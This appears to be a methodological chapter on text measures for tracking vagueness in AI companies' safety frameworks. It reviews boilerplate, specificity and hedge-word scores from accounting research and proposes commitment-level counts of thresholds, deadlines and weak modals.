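These measures are most useful for deciding which parts of a framework a person should read. A typical framework has at most a few hundred sentences, so a researcher can use a program to match them to sentences in the previous version, set aside the identical pairs and read the rest. If the company has only lightly edited the document, a word processor's comparison function is enough. Sentence matching works better if the document has been reorganized, and a language model can suggest pairs where the company has reworded a passage. A person should confirm those pairs, since a sentence and its negation can look like a good match.

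The researcher should read every changed pair, however small the change. Reading only the most heavily edited pairs would miss the change from "will" to "may", which scores 0.96 under sentence matching. Before recording an unmatched sentence as an addition or deletion, the researcher should search for it again in the rest of the framework and in companion documents.

Identical sentences also limit how much vaguer a framework can have become. If 54 of 60 commitments are the same word for word, at most six can have become vaguer through rewording. The other 54 can still change in meaning if the company redefines a term they use. For example, the pausing sentence would require much less if a new glossary defined "safeguards" to include a warning message to users. The researcher should therefore compare the definitions first, then reread every commitment that uses a redefined term.

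## Measuring wording shared across companies

Companies copy from one another as well as from their own earlier documents. A developer could publish a completely new framework, with a stickiness of zero, and most of its sentences could still resemble those of its competitors. Researchers measure this overlap with boilerplate scores. They generally assume that readers learn little about a company from wording that many companies share. That assumption is less reliable for frameworks, because many developers can make the same clear promise.

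### Scoring shared phrases

The usual method has four steps:

1. List every n-gram in each company's document, stopping at the end of each sentence.
2. Keep the n-grams that appear in at least a set share of the companies' documents.
3. Flag every sentence that contains one or more of them.
4. Divide the number of words in the flagged sentences by the number of words in the document.

Suppose four companies publish the very short frameworks below, and a researcher looks for 4-word phrases that appear in at least 75% of them. The only such phrase is "we are committed to", which three of the four companies use.

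| Company | Framework | Flagged words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | We are committed to safety. Our Leeds team tests each model for 20 days. | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| B | We are committed to safety. Outside experts review our results. | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| C | We are committed to publishing every test result within 30 days of release. | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| D | Our leadership takes appropriate precautions. | 0 of 5 | 0% |

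Company C's promise is one that anyone can check, but it gets the highest score because four common words flag the whole sentence. Company D's promise is the vaguest and scores zero. If the researcher used 8-word phrases instead, all four companies would score zero.

### Evidence from 42 countries

In *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) applied this method to 87,608 English-language annual reports covering 1998 to 2011. The reports came from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries, not including the United States. Lang and Stice-Lawrence chose 4-word phrases because 3-word phrases had worked less well in early tests.

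Lang and Stice-Lawrence first flagged sentences with a phrase that appeared in at least 60% of the reports from the company's home country. This caught some boilerplate, but also ordinary expressions such as "as a result of" and wording that regulations required. They reasoned that these ordinary and required phrases would be the most common, so they excluded any sentence with a phrase that appeared in more than 80% of the country's reports or at least 75% of the whole collection. On US filings, this rule removed mandatory passages such as the report on internal controls. It can also remove too much, since a standard warning may be excluded just because it begins with "As a result of".

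The average report scored 7%. To find out whether the score had anything to do with how well informed investors were, Lang and Stice-Lawrence combined it with the Fog index, a readability formula based on long sentences and long words. They then compared each company with itself over time, adjusting for its size, profits and other characteristics. A one-unit rise in the combined score went with:

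- less liquid shares, meaning shares that are harder to trade (the price failed to move on an extra 2.2% of trading days, compared with an average of 28%)
- 0.46 fewer analysts following the company, compared with an average of 5.4
- mutual-fund ownership 0.8 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 10.7%.

Boilerplate and Fog each gave results in the same direction when tested separately, with boilerplate contributing more. Lang and Stice-Lawrence were reluctant to conclude that the wording caused these differences. They had somewhat better evidence from 2005, when many companies had to switch to International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Boilerplate fell at those companies relative to companies that never switched. The number of analysts following a company generally rose after the change, but hardly at all for companies whose boilerplate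 and Fog had increased most. *Discussion of “Textual analysis and international financial reporting”* (Chen and Li, 2015) examined other possible explanations for both the change in the reports and the link to investors.

Dyer and colleagues found that after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in 2005, companies with stable share prices used more boilerplate in their risk disclosures than companies with volatile prices did. The stable companies presumably had less risk to discuss, so they wrote as one would expect if companies use standard wording when they have little of their own to report.

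However, Lang and Stice-Lawrence also measured shared vocabulary that they treated as a benefit, because it should make companies easier to compare. They calculated the cosine similarity between each report and those of up to 30 companies of similar size in the same industry. Companies whose reports were more similar to those of US companies tended to have more liquid shares and more analysts following them. A researcher who finds that safety frameworks are becoming more alike could therefore cite the same study as evidence that they are getting worse or that they are getting better.

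### Different rules for counting a phrase

Published boilerplate scores follow quite different rules:

| Study | Documents | Phrase length | Share of documents | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and Stice-Lawrence | Annual reports outside the US | 4 words | 60% to 80% of the country's reports, and under 75% of all reports | 7% |
| Dyer and colleagues | US 10-Ks | 4 words | At least 75% of companies that year | 29% |
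| Aikawa and Yoshida | Risk sections of Japanese annual reports | 8 words | At least 30% of companies that year | 33% |

The first two rules are nearly opposites, although Lang and Stice-Lawrence worked on both studies and the later one describes its measure as similar. Dyer and colleagues set no upper limit, so they count a phrase that appears in 85% of reports as boilerplate, while the 2015 rule excludes any sentence containing it. A phrase in 65% of reports counts only under the 2015 rule. The gap between 7% and 29% therefore doesn't mean that US companies use four times as much boilerplate as others.

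The trends differ too. Outside the US, the median score rose from 5.9% in 1998 to 7.9% in 2004, then fell to 5.4% in 2011. In US reports, the number of boilerplate words tripled between 1996 and 2013, growing faster than total length. Some of this difference may be real, but measuring how much would require applying the same rule to both sets of reports.

Aikawa and Yoshida took their settings from earlier research on Japanese companies. They suggest that Japanese needs longer phrases because the software divides it into smaller units than English words. After Japan's 2019 reform, their boilerplate score only moved from 32.9% to 32.8% while specificity fell by about a tenth, so documents can lose detail even when their boilerplate score is steady.

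### The problem with twelve frameworks

Adding one framework to a collection of twelve can change the share of frameworks containing a given phrase by nearly 8 percentage points, which is enough to change which phrases count as boilerplate.

With twelve frameworks, a phrase must appear in at least nine to count as boilerplate at a 75% cut-off, and in at least four at a 30% cut-off. Suppose nine contain "commensurate with the risk". If a thirteenth developer publishes a framework without those words, the phrase's share drops to 69% and it no longer qualifies at the 75% cut-off. A company with 5% of its words in sentences flagged only for that phrase would then score 5 points lower without having edited anything. The reverse can happen at the 30% cut-off. A phrase in three of the twelve frameworks doesn't qualify, but if the thirteenth framework also uses it, the phrase becomes boilerplate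 in all four.

Applying the 2015 study's home-country limits would be even stranger. With twelve frameworks, a phrase would have to appear in eight or nine of them to fall between 60% and 80%. If it spread to a tenth framework, it would stop counting as boilerplate, and the measure would exclude every sentence containing it.

The number of frameworks has also grown, which affects any trend. By the end of 2024, only five of the twelve developers had published one, so a phrase had to appear in at least two documents to meet a 30% cut-off. By the end of February 2025, all twelve had, and a phrase had to appear in at least four. A phrase used by two of the first five developers and none of the other seven would have stopped counting as boilerplate within those two months.

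Counting versions instead of companies can also make one company's wording look shared. Anthropic wrote nine of the 31 distinct versions in Zhu's collection, or 29%. If it published one more, any phrase that appeared in all ten would pass a 30% cut-off, even if no other company had used it.

A researcher who still wants a boilerplate score should count each company once, score every year against the same group of companies, and repeat the calculation, leaving out a different company each time. If leaving out one company reverses the trend, the score is too unstable to use.

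### Copied treaties and meaningless bond clauses

A larger sample would make the score more stable but would not show whether shared wording is vague. Treaties and bond contracts both contain a lot of copied text, but the copying has very different results in each.

Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared 211 trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. For each one, they looked for the existing agreement that shared the most text with it, counting any run of at least five identical words as a match. The median agreement shared 69% of its text with that agreement, and two shared 99%. The results changed little with the definition of a match. Accepting 3-word runs raised the average overlap by 7 points, and requiring whole sentences to match lowered it by 10.

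Some of the copying was careless. Canada's agreement with Peru contains annexes labelled "Schedule of Colombia", apparently because Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time. But a copied article binds the governments that sign it as much as an original one would. The overlap is even greater in important substantive chapters, according to the abstract of the study's published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). Allee and Elsig also point to investment treaties, where supposedly boilerplate clauses on disputes between investors and governments have had major effects on the governments that signed them.

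A contract clause can lose its meaning through repetition. Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, studied the pari passu clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), a standard clause in government bonds that almost nobody seems to understand. In 2011, New York courts began to issue decisions that arguably misinterpreted one version of it and put a multitrillion-dollar market at risk. Meaningful revisions did not start to appear until late 2014, and in the meantime borrowers issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected wording.

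In *Black Hole Apparitions*, a response to this research, Bernstein (2017) summarises how a clause is supposed to reach that state. Drafters repeat it by rote, essentially random variations appear, and no court or industry body confirms what it means. As the variations multiply, fewer contracts share exactly the same phrase, so a boilerplate score can fall while the clause becomes harder to interpret.

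A copied rule on import duties and a copied pari passu clause in a bond could both score 100% for shared wording, even if they differ greatly in vagueness as defined for frameworks. The import rule may be perfectly clear, since the parties can tell which duties would break it. The bond clause is extremely vague if nobody can say which payments it forbids.

### Where shared wording in frameworks comes from

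Some wording shared by developers may come from legislation. For example, several developers might turn SB 53's deadline for announcing changes into a promise: "We will publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days." The deadline is precise, although readers could disagree about what is material. But a developer would promise almost nothing if it only listed the law's ten topics with "our approach to" in front of each.

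The cut-off also affects whether text copied from SB 53 counts as boilerplate. By September 2026, only six of the twelve developers had published a new version since the law took effect. If all six copied a sentence from the law and the others had nothing similar, the sentence would appear in 50% of current frameworks. It would count as boilerplate at a 30% cut-off but not at 60% or 75%. A rise in the score during 2026 might therefore reflect the new law, even if developers wrote as clearly as before.

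Developers might also use an industry template. Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, considers whether the theory about bond clauses applies to standard terms from trade associations and companies that sell forms. These providers are more likely to be non-profit organisations than the law firms that drafted the bond contracts. A template for frameworks could contain a tested definition of a threshold, or a sentence such as "We follow industry best practices to secure our models", which leaves each company to decide what the best practices are.

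Finally, boilerplate scores can rise because a good practice has spread. For example, one developer might promise outside testers at least 20 working days with each model, and eight others might replace their promise of "sufficient time" with the same sentence. Those eight frameworks would be clearer, but all nine boilerplate scores might go up, and a reader who treats boilerplate as a sign of low quality would mistake the improvement for a decline.

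The treaty method is a better way to find shared passages in a small collection. A researcher would compare each framework only with those that other developers had already published, so a thirteenth framework could be scored without changing the earlier results. The comparison should exclude the company's own previous versions, because stickiness already measures how much a company reuses its own text. Allee and Elsig found that nearly all the heaviest copying in treaties involved a country reusing one of its own treaties.

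The researcher can then look for each shared passage in SB 53 and the EU Code, find the earliest framework that contains it, and judge whether an outsider could tell if a company had broken it. Dates alone do not show who copied whom, because two developers that publish the same sentence a month apart may both have taken it from a draft law.

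## Counting names, numbers and dates as a measure of specificity

A specificity score can be calculated from a single text, while stickiness and boilerplate scores require other texts for comparison. Its premise is that a writer who names a particular company, city or sum of money tells the reader more than one who writes "a supplier" or "a significant amount". Reasonable evidence from annual reports supports this, but the score works poorly on safety frameworks.

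### How to compute the score

Tagging such items is called named-entity recognition. The program, or recogniser, learns to do it from sentences that people have labelled. It uses clues such as capital letters and neighbouring words to classify "Washington", for example, as a person or a place.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used a named-entity recogniser from Stanford University to count the people, locations, organisations, percentages, amounts of money, times and dates in Item 1A of the 10-K. They divided the count by the number of words, excluding very common ones such as "the" and "of".

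The paper illustrates the idea with two invented sentences. The specific one, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", contains two items, "China" and "Microsoft". Six words remain after leaving out "our", "on" and "for", so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. (Dividing by all nine words would give 0.22.) The generic one, "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", contains no items and scores 0.

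Anyone repeating the calculation has to decide whether to count names or the words in them, because Hope and colleagues describe their count both ways. "National Highway Traffic Safety Administration", for example, could count as one or five. Plain numbers are not among the seven types, so "40 of the 100 tasks" adds nothing to the score. Only some recognisers count a length of time, such as "20 working days", as a date.

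### Specific risk factors and investors

Hope and colleagues scored 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 and found about five specific items per 100 words. The average fell from 5.57% to 5.22% over the period, in line with the longer decline that Dyer and colleagues found. Companies gave more details each year, but the average risk section grew faster, from 4,193 words to 6,051.

Companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific risk factors, perhaps because they had more to hide from competitors. Companies with more debt or more volatile share prices wrote more specific ones. Industry, year and all the company characteristics that Hope and colleagues tested together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. A company's score for risk factors was almost uncorrelated with its score for management's discussion of results (0.08), so one section is a poor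 guide to the rest of a document.

To see whether investors used the details, Hope and colleagues looked at share prices in the three trading days around each filing. After subtracting the expected return, they found an average price move of about 4%, up or down. A score one standard deviation higher, or about three more items per 100 words, was associated with a move 0.08 percentage points larger. Year-to-year changes in a company's score were also linked to changes in the market's reaction, a result more relevant to comparing successive versions of a framework. Dates and amounts of money had the clearest effects. The names of people, places and organisations, as a group, had no statistically significant effect.

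Companies that write in detail might simply be companies whose share prices move more. Hope and colleagues checked whether the scores from 2006 reports could "predict" price moves at the same companies in 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factors, and found that they could not. This is limited reassurance, because the test covered only 4,158 reports and was imprecise. Judging by its margin of error, even an effect as large as the original would not have been statistically significant.

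Hope and colleagues also studied forecasts by analysts at Morgan Stanley, who must give optimistic, central and pessimistic valuations of each share. A wide range between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should mean that the price is hard to predict. The 627 observations all came from companies in the top or bottom fifth for specificity. In the top fifth, when the range was wider by 10% of the central valuation, the forecast error a year later was about 1.6 percentage points larger. In the bottom fifth, the error was about 0.5 points larger, an increase not distinguishable from zero. Analysts apparently judged their own uncertainty better when companies gave more details, although all of these analysts worked for one bank.

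### Whether the score meant specificity

To check the score, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate 95 fairly short risk sections from 1 ("not specific at all") to 5 ("very specific"), and received 94 ratings. When the sections were sorted into fifths by computer score, the average rating rose steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest. The correlation between individual ratings and scores was 0.51, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

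The students' instructions make this result less persuasive. They define specific information as information that cannot apply to other companies, then illustrate the scale with five versions of a sentence about competition. The least specific version mentions only "the firm" and "other firms". The second adds the United States, the third adds Google and Microsoft, the fourth adds their search products, and the fifth adds a figure of 30%. Most of these additions are items that the program counts, so the students had learned to rate documents partly by the program's own rule. The test would have been stronger if the students had seen only the definition.

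Hope and colleagues also cite a 2015 lawsuit against the retailer Wayfair for allegedly failing to name its competitor Overstock in its risk factors. The lawsuit suggests that a missing name can matter to investors. But risk factors mostly describe dangers and contain few promises, so neither the lawsuit nor the student ratings are evidence about whether a reader can tell which actions would break a promise.

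### Counting only the numbers

A simpler measure counts only numbers. *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2012) counted them in the footnotes to US companies' financial statements, which contained 1,102 numbers on average. The count had a correlation of 0.71 with the logarithm of the number of words, so it largely measured length. Blankespoor warns that more disclosure may not be better disclosure, because more numbers can also mean more noise for investors to sift through.

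The count can also rise for reasons unrelated to what a company has to report. When the SEC began requiring the largest companies to label every number in their footnotes so that computers could read it, those companies added about 135 numbers each, or 7%, although the SEC had not asked for any new information. Blankespoor thought some companies might have filled empty table cells with zeros to make labelling easier, but still found the increase after excluding zeros.

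A program that counts numbers in a safety framework would need to skip many more of them, such as those in "Version 3.4", "Article 55" and "Level 3", which don't measure anything.

### Looking for instructions behind words like "must"

Rostami and Karlsson (2024), in *Qualitative content analysis of actionable advice in information security policies*, came closer to measuring vagueness. They studied the rules that 15 Swedish public agencies give their staff about passwords, e-mail and similar matters. Their metric, keyword loss of specificity, is the share of sentences with words such as "must", "shall" or "never" that do not give a clear instruction:

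keyword loss of specificity = keyword sentences without a clear instruction / all keyword sentences

Rostami and Karlsson found 890 sentences with at least one of nine Swedish keywords and read each of them. "Passwords must not be given over the phone" counted as a clear instruction. "All staff must exercise caution when using e-mail" did not, and neither did a rule that orders must reach the IT department "in good time", because employees could interpret those words differently. They found that 596 of the 890 sentences (67%) were not clear instructions. In individual policies, that share ranged from 14% to 92%.

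None of these three examples contains a name, number or date, so an entity count would score them all 0. The keyword metric separates them because a person has judged whether an employee could act on each one. That judgement is also the metric's weak point, because the two researchers divided the sentences between them and discussed the doubtful cases, but report no measure of how well they agreed. The metric also groups vague instructions with sentences never meant as instructions, and it omits any instruction that contains none of the keywords.

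Results can depend heavily on what counts as a clear instruction. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) applied the metric to 48 reports from online tools that tell companies which parts of the EU's AI Act apply to them. The average loss was 84% when only practical steps counted as instructions, and 33% when statements of legal duties also counted. Someone scoring frameworks would face the same choice with a sentence such as "We must comply with Article 55", which states a duty but not what it involves.

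### How readers respond to specific text

Experiments can test the effect of specific wording more directly, because the researcher controls everything else in the text. In *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments* (Arikan, 2022), people without professional investing experience read about a risk they already had some information about. Those who read a generic description reacted less strongly at first than those who read a specific one.

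*Fruitless effort?* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied descriptions of how a company manages its risks, which are more like the contents of a safety framework. Nonprofessional investors judged the company more favourably after reading a specific description than after reading none, but a generic description made almost no difference. A second experiment indicated that the effect was not due to specific descriptions being longer.

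However, *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* (Yoo and Tan, 2025) reports experiments in which specific wording had mixed effects. More specific wording made people more willing to invest when the text concentrated on the causes of a risk, but less willing when it concentrated on the consequences. To give invented examples, a specific cause is "Our only chip supplier is in Osaka, where an earthquake could stop production," and a specific consequence is "A shortage of chips could cost us $40 million and close our Leeds plant for six weeks."

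Yoo and Tan attribute this to whether readers felt the risk was knowable rather than a matter of chance. Details about causes strengthened that feeling, and details about consequences weakened it. Yoo's 2018 thesis, an earlier version of the research, found that managers' credibility rose and fell in the same way.

A framework usually discusses both causes and consequences, such as how a model might help someone make a weapon and how many people could die. More specific text could therefore raise or lower readers' confidence in the developer. None of these experiments tested whether readers can tell what the developer has promised.

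### Why the score fails on frameworks

Even in annual reports, some names give readers little information about the company. Hope and colleagues reprint the risk factors of Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle parts, as an example of highly specific disclosure. One paragraph names the company's five main customers and gives each one's share of sales for three years. Another names the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and the agency that administers it. Both paragraphs raise the specificity score, although almost any US maker of vehicle parts could print the second.

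Frameworks offer many opportunities for the second kind of detail. Consider this invented sentence, which mentions METR, a group that evaluates AI models:

> Since March 2025 we have worked with METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

It has three specific items and nine words after the common ones come out, so its score is 0.33, about six times the average for risk factors. It commits the developer to nothing. Now compare it with an invented commitment:

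> If a model completes more than 40 of the 100 tasks in our Pathogen Test, the head of security will stop all training immediately.

An outsider with access to the results could easily say what would break this promise, but it contains none of the seven types of item, so it should score 0. A recogniser might mistake "Pathogen Test" for an organisation, which would raise the score for the wrong reason.

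Laws and products are not among the seven types either, but a program may still tag the "EU" in "EU AI Act" as an organisation, and some other recognisers are designed to count laws and products. Developers have had more laws and regulators to mention since California and the EU introduced their rules, so specificity scores could rise from 2025 to 2026 even if every promise became vaguer.

Recognisers can also miss the names that matter most. They are generally trained on news articles and similar text, which rarely mention OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels or the benchmarks (standard tests) that developers use. If a program recognises a committee's name in one version of a framework but misses it in the next, the specificity score will fall even though the committee's role hasn't changed.

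The score can also miss the loss of an important number. Google DeepMind removed "2x" and "2020–2024" from its threshold for AI progress. A recogniser might have counted "2020–2024" as a date, but "2x", the actual threshold, is not one of the seven types, so its removal would not have affected the score.

### A count for commitments

A better measure for frameworks would ignore everything except commitments and count only details that help a reader decide whether the company has kept them. Five kinds of detail do this:

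| Detail | Example that counts | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | "more than 40 of the 100 tasks" | "a high score" |
| Deadline | "within 30 days of release" | "promptly" |
| Named responsible role | "the head of security" | "senior leaders" |
| Named test | "the Pathogen Test described in Appendix B" | "rigorous evaluations" |
| Stated consequence | "we will stop all training" | "we will take appropriate action" |

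Thresholds include minimum amounts, such as a number of hours or testers. A role counts if it identifies one position or committee, even if the text doesn't name the person. A test counts only if the framework describes it or refers readers to a description. A consequence is something the company will do when a stated condition is met, and it must be definite enough for a reader to tell whether it has happened.

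Each kind of detail counts at most once per commitment, so a sentence with four dates cannot make up for three sentences with none. The score is then

details per commitment = total number of details / number of commitments

The invented promise of "at least 20 working days" of outside testing "before release" has two details, a minimum and a deadline. Replacing the minimum with "sufficient time" lowers the count to one. Changing 20 days to 5, or limiting the promise to downloadable models, leaves the count at two, as it should. Adding the name of a law or a partner organisation doesn't change the count.

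The count can still be too low or too high. "We will never publish the weights of our models" is a clear promise, but it has no details to count. If the developer changed the Pathogen Test commitment so that the head of security will "consider next steps within 30 days", the count would be four (a threshold, a test, a role and a deadline), but nobody could tell what the company would do about the result.

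For this reason, a count is more useful for comparing two versions of the same commitment than for ranking different commitments or companies. The researcher should also report the five kinds of detail separately, because a commitment that gains a deadline and loses its consequence has the same total, although the loss may matter far more.

### Testing the new count

Two people should first code the same commitments independently, without knowing which version is newer. They should report their agreement separately for each kind of detail, because they may agree almost perfectly on deadlines and hardly at all on what counts as a definite consequence. There are only 19 pairs of consecutive versions, so they could code every commitment instead of a sample.

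Before a program could do the counting, somebody would have to compare its results with the human coding for each kind of detail. The program would need a list of each developer's committees, capability levels and tests, and the comparison should include developers whose frameworks were not used to build the program. A language model would need the same check, since such models disagree even on the original entity count.

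It is harder to show that the count tracks vagueness. Researchers can test this by asking informed readers which actions would break each version of a commitment. The instructions should not mention names or numbers, because doing so would repeat the problem with the student ratings. The examples should include clear promises without details and detailed promises that leave the main action open, because the count is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

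## Counting hedge words and modal verbs

A reader who suspects that a company has softened its framework will probably look first for words like "may" and "could". These are modal verbs, which show whether something is possible, permissible or obligatory. A dictionary count tallies them and other hedge words, such as "approximately", by checking every word of a document against a list. In a framework, the total includes both hedges about what a model might do and hedges about what the company will do, and only the second kind affects the company's promises.

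### Word lists for financial text

The best-known lists come from *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011), which studied 50,115 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2008. Earlier researchers had often used a Harvard word list, designed for psychology and sociology, to measure how negative a company's report sounded. The paper found that 73.8% of the "negative" words this list picked out were not usually negative in a financial report. "Tax", "cost" and "liability" are ordinary accounting terms, and "vice" usually referred to a vice-president. Some errors could also distort comparisons between industries. For example, "mine" accounted for over a quarter of the "negative" words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines.

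Loughran and McDonald made six new lists, three of which deal with hedging and obligation:

| List | Number of words | Examples | Average share of a 10-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 285 | approximate, depend, fluctuate, indefinite | 1.20% |
| Weak modal | 27 | could, might, possibly, depending | 0.43% |
| Strong modal | 19 | must, will, always, highest | 0.26% |

Loughran and McDonald's "modal" words include some that aren't verbs but express a level of confidence. In a framework that mentions "the highest capability level", "highest" would therefore count as a strong modal.

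The lists have changed since 2011, and copies of them differ. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) gives the year each word was added to or removed from a list. The documentation for *data_dictionary_LoughranMcDonald*, a copy of the 2014 lists for the programming language R, shows 68 strong modal words and no weak ones. Anyone who relied on that copy would count no weak modals in any framework.

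### Simple shares and weighted counts

The simplest score is the number of listed words divided by the number of words in the document. Loughran and McDonald also tried a weighted count, known as tf.idf, which gives each listed word that appears in a document this weight:

weight = (1 + log(times the word appears in the document)) / (1 + log(a)) × log(documents in the collection / documents containing the word)

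Here a is the document's average word count, which adjusts for length. The logarithm in the first part keeps a word that appears ten times from counting ten times as much as one that appears once. The last part reduces the weight of words that many documents use. With these weights, the Harvard list predicted share prices about as well as the new negative list, because many of the words it misclassified are very common and so get less weight.

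The same weights would be a mistake for frameworks. If all twelve developers use "may", the last part of the formula is log(12/12), which is zero, so every "may" gets a weight of zero. A simple share is better here because the most common modal verbs matter most.

### What the counts predicted

Loughran and McDonald compared the simple proportion of words from each list in a company's report with the company's stock return over four days, starting on the day it filed the report. Companies that used more uncertainty words or weak modals had lower returns, but so did companies that used more strong modals. For each list, a proportion one standard deviation higher went with a return roughly 0.13 to 0.16 percentage points lower. Higher proportions on all three lists also predicted more volatile stock prices over the following year.

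In another test, companies that used more strong modals were more likely to disclose a serious weakness in their accounting controls within 18 months. The simple share of weak modals had no clear link to such disclosures. Frequent use of "must" and "will" is therefore not evidence that a company is well run. Loughran and McDonald caution that wording may simply reflect other information in the report.

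Kim (2018), in *The Effect of Uncertain and Weak Modal Words in 10-K Filings*, found that hedging can accompany better information. Analysts made more accurate forecasts, and disagreed less, when companies used more uncertain and weak modal words. Kim suggests that analysts may have worked harder on these filings, or that managers may have used the words to signal real uncertainty about earnings.

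Cookson, Moon and Noh (2020), in *Imprecise and Informative*, used 433 sentences that Wikipedia users had tagged for "weasel words" to build a different list. It includes "various" and "number of", and its most frequent words hardly overlap with those on the uncertainty and modal lists. Companies that used more of these words had higher returns over the ten weeks after filing, and the gains did not reverse. The words often appeared near terms about research and future plans, so Cookson and colleagues concluded that companies were describing promising but unsettled prospects.

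These results show that hedge words can carry information for investors, though the direction of that information depends on the word list. None of the results shows whether a reader can tell what a company has promised to do.

### Hedged risks and hedged duties

The table shows an invented 50-word framework paragraph, one sentence per row. The weak modals counted are "may", "might" and "could".

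| Sentence | Weak modal | Subject | Commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could help attackers find software flaws. | could | The model | No, it describes a risk |
| We may miss some attacks. | may | The company | No, it describes a risk |
| We will test each model before release. | None | The company | Yes |
| Where appropriate, we will share the results. | None | The company | Yes |
| We may delay release if the Safety Officer deems it necessary. | may | The company | Yes |
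| Approved researchers may request access. | may | Researchers | No, it gives permission |
| Our security team reviews access every month. | None | The company's staff | Yes |

The whole paragraph has four weak modals, or 8% of its words. Only two have the company as their subject. The other two describe what a model could do and what researchers are free to do, so they don't affect the company's duties.

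Even the lower count is too high, because it includes the "may" in "We may miss some attacks". The company is the subject of that sentence, but "may" expresses possibility and the company promises nothing. Counting only commitments leaves one weak modal, the "may" in "We may delay release", which leaves the company free to act or not.

If the next version omits the first sentence and changes "will test" to "may test", the paragraph will still have four weak modals, although the company will no longer have to test its models. The number of weak modals in commitments will rise from one to two. If a company instead adds a page about newly discovered dangers, its total will probably rise because people usually describe risks with "could" and "might", but its promises will be the same.

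This problem affects a large share of any hedge count. In *Between the Hedges*, Cassidy (2015) counted hedges in 106 10-Ks using a much broader list, and "may" and "could" still made up almost a third of the total. Cassidy also used a dependency parser, a program that identifies which words in a sentence depend on which others, to find the words each hedge affects. In a framework, a parser could find the verb that goes with each "may" and that verb's subject.

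A person would still need to check the results. In "Access may be revoked", the grammatical subject is "access", but the company would do the revoking. "Researchers may not copy the model" is a prohibition, although it contains a weak modal. "We may not release the model" could be a prohibition or a prediction. A program that ignores capital letters will also count the month in "May 2026" as a modal.

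### Open-ended promises without a hedge word

In the invented paragraph, "Where appropriate, we will share the results" has no weak modal, and a program would count its "will" as a strong one. Yet the company can withhold any result by deciding that sharing it would be inappropriate. The University of Notre Dame's base dictionary excludes phrases, so a program that relies on it cannot look up "where appropriate" or "if deemed necessary". Counting "necessary" alone would not solve the problem, because the word also appears in fairly clear promises, such as "We will give testers the necessary passwords".

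Companies can also leave a decision to a named officer. "The Safety Officer will decide whether to delay release" sounds firm and makes clear who is responsible, but it gives no criteria for the decision, so no outsider could say the officer had decided wrongly.

Counting modal verbs misses commitments written in the present tense. "Our security team reviews access every month" is a clear promise with no modal verb. If an editor changes "reviews" to "will review", the number of strong modals rises and weak modals fall as a share of all modals, but the company has promised nothing new. The denominator should therefore be the number of commitments, including those without a modal.

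A short list of phrases can catch some of the open conditions. Loughran and McDonald (2016) advise in *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance* that a few unambiguous words or phrases produce fewer errors than a long list. For frameworks, the list might include "where appropriate", "as needed", "if deemed necessary", "at our discretion" and the "as appropriate" that Stelling and colleagues found. Someone should read each match, because a company may define the condition elsewhere, as in "where appropriate under the criteria in Appendix A". Companies could also easily avoid the phrases on a short list if it were published.

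### When a language model drafts the new version

A company might write one version of its framework by hand and use a language model to draft the next. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted seven expressions of obligation, including "must", "should" and "have to", in several kinds of writing, and found that models and people use them at different rates. In stories written from the same prompts, people used these expressions 25.7 times per 10,000 words and OpenAI's GPT-4o used them 7.6 times. The gap was smaller in answers to questions, where people used them 29.2 times and ChatGPT 21.8 times.

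Models used some modal verbs less often than people did and others more often. Averaged across question answering and narratives drawn from news articles, models used "should" 4.6 times per 10,000 words, compared with 6.1 for people, and "must" 3.4 times, compared with 2.5. If the same ratios applied to a framework with 40 uses of "should" and 20 of "must", a version drafted by a model would have about 30 and 27. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the company had made its promises firmer, when the difference came from drafting with a model.

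That calculation is only an illustration, because Hart and colleagues tested no corporate policies and did not count "may", "could", "will" or "shall". The difference also depended on the kind of writing, and in encyclopedia-style text the results for people and models overlapped. Newer models may also behave differently. The closest evidence on hedging comes from Yao and Liu (2025), which Hart and colleagues cite. It found that ChatGPT used fewer hedges than people did in academic book reviews. These results are a reason to check for a drafting effect, but researchers cannot use them to work out how large a correction to make.

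One way to check whether a change in the counts reflects style or policy is to count the same verbs in passages that contain no commitments. If "should" becomes rarer there too, a change of style is a likely explanation. Another is to have a language model rewrite the old version several times, with instructions to keep the meaning. How often it changes a modal verb would give a rough idea of how much the counts can move without any change of policy.

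Published words require the same thing whether a person or a language model wrote them. If "We will test each model" becomes "We may test each model", the commitment is weaker even if a language model made the change and nobody at the company noticed. AI drafting mainly makes it harder to infer a company's intentions from changes in the word counts of its documents.

### A count for the company's own promises

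The most defensible modal count for frameworks is the share of commitments in which "may", "might" or "could" applies to something the company would do:

weak-modal share = commitments with a weak modal on the company's action / all commitments

In the invented paragraph, the share is one in four. The count leaves out statements about risks, permission given to other people, and prohibitions with "may not", but includes passive sentences if the company would carry out the action. Verbs such as "should" and "aim to" need the finer scale that researchers use when they code obligation by hand, which runs from "must" down to "may".

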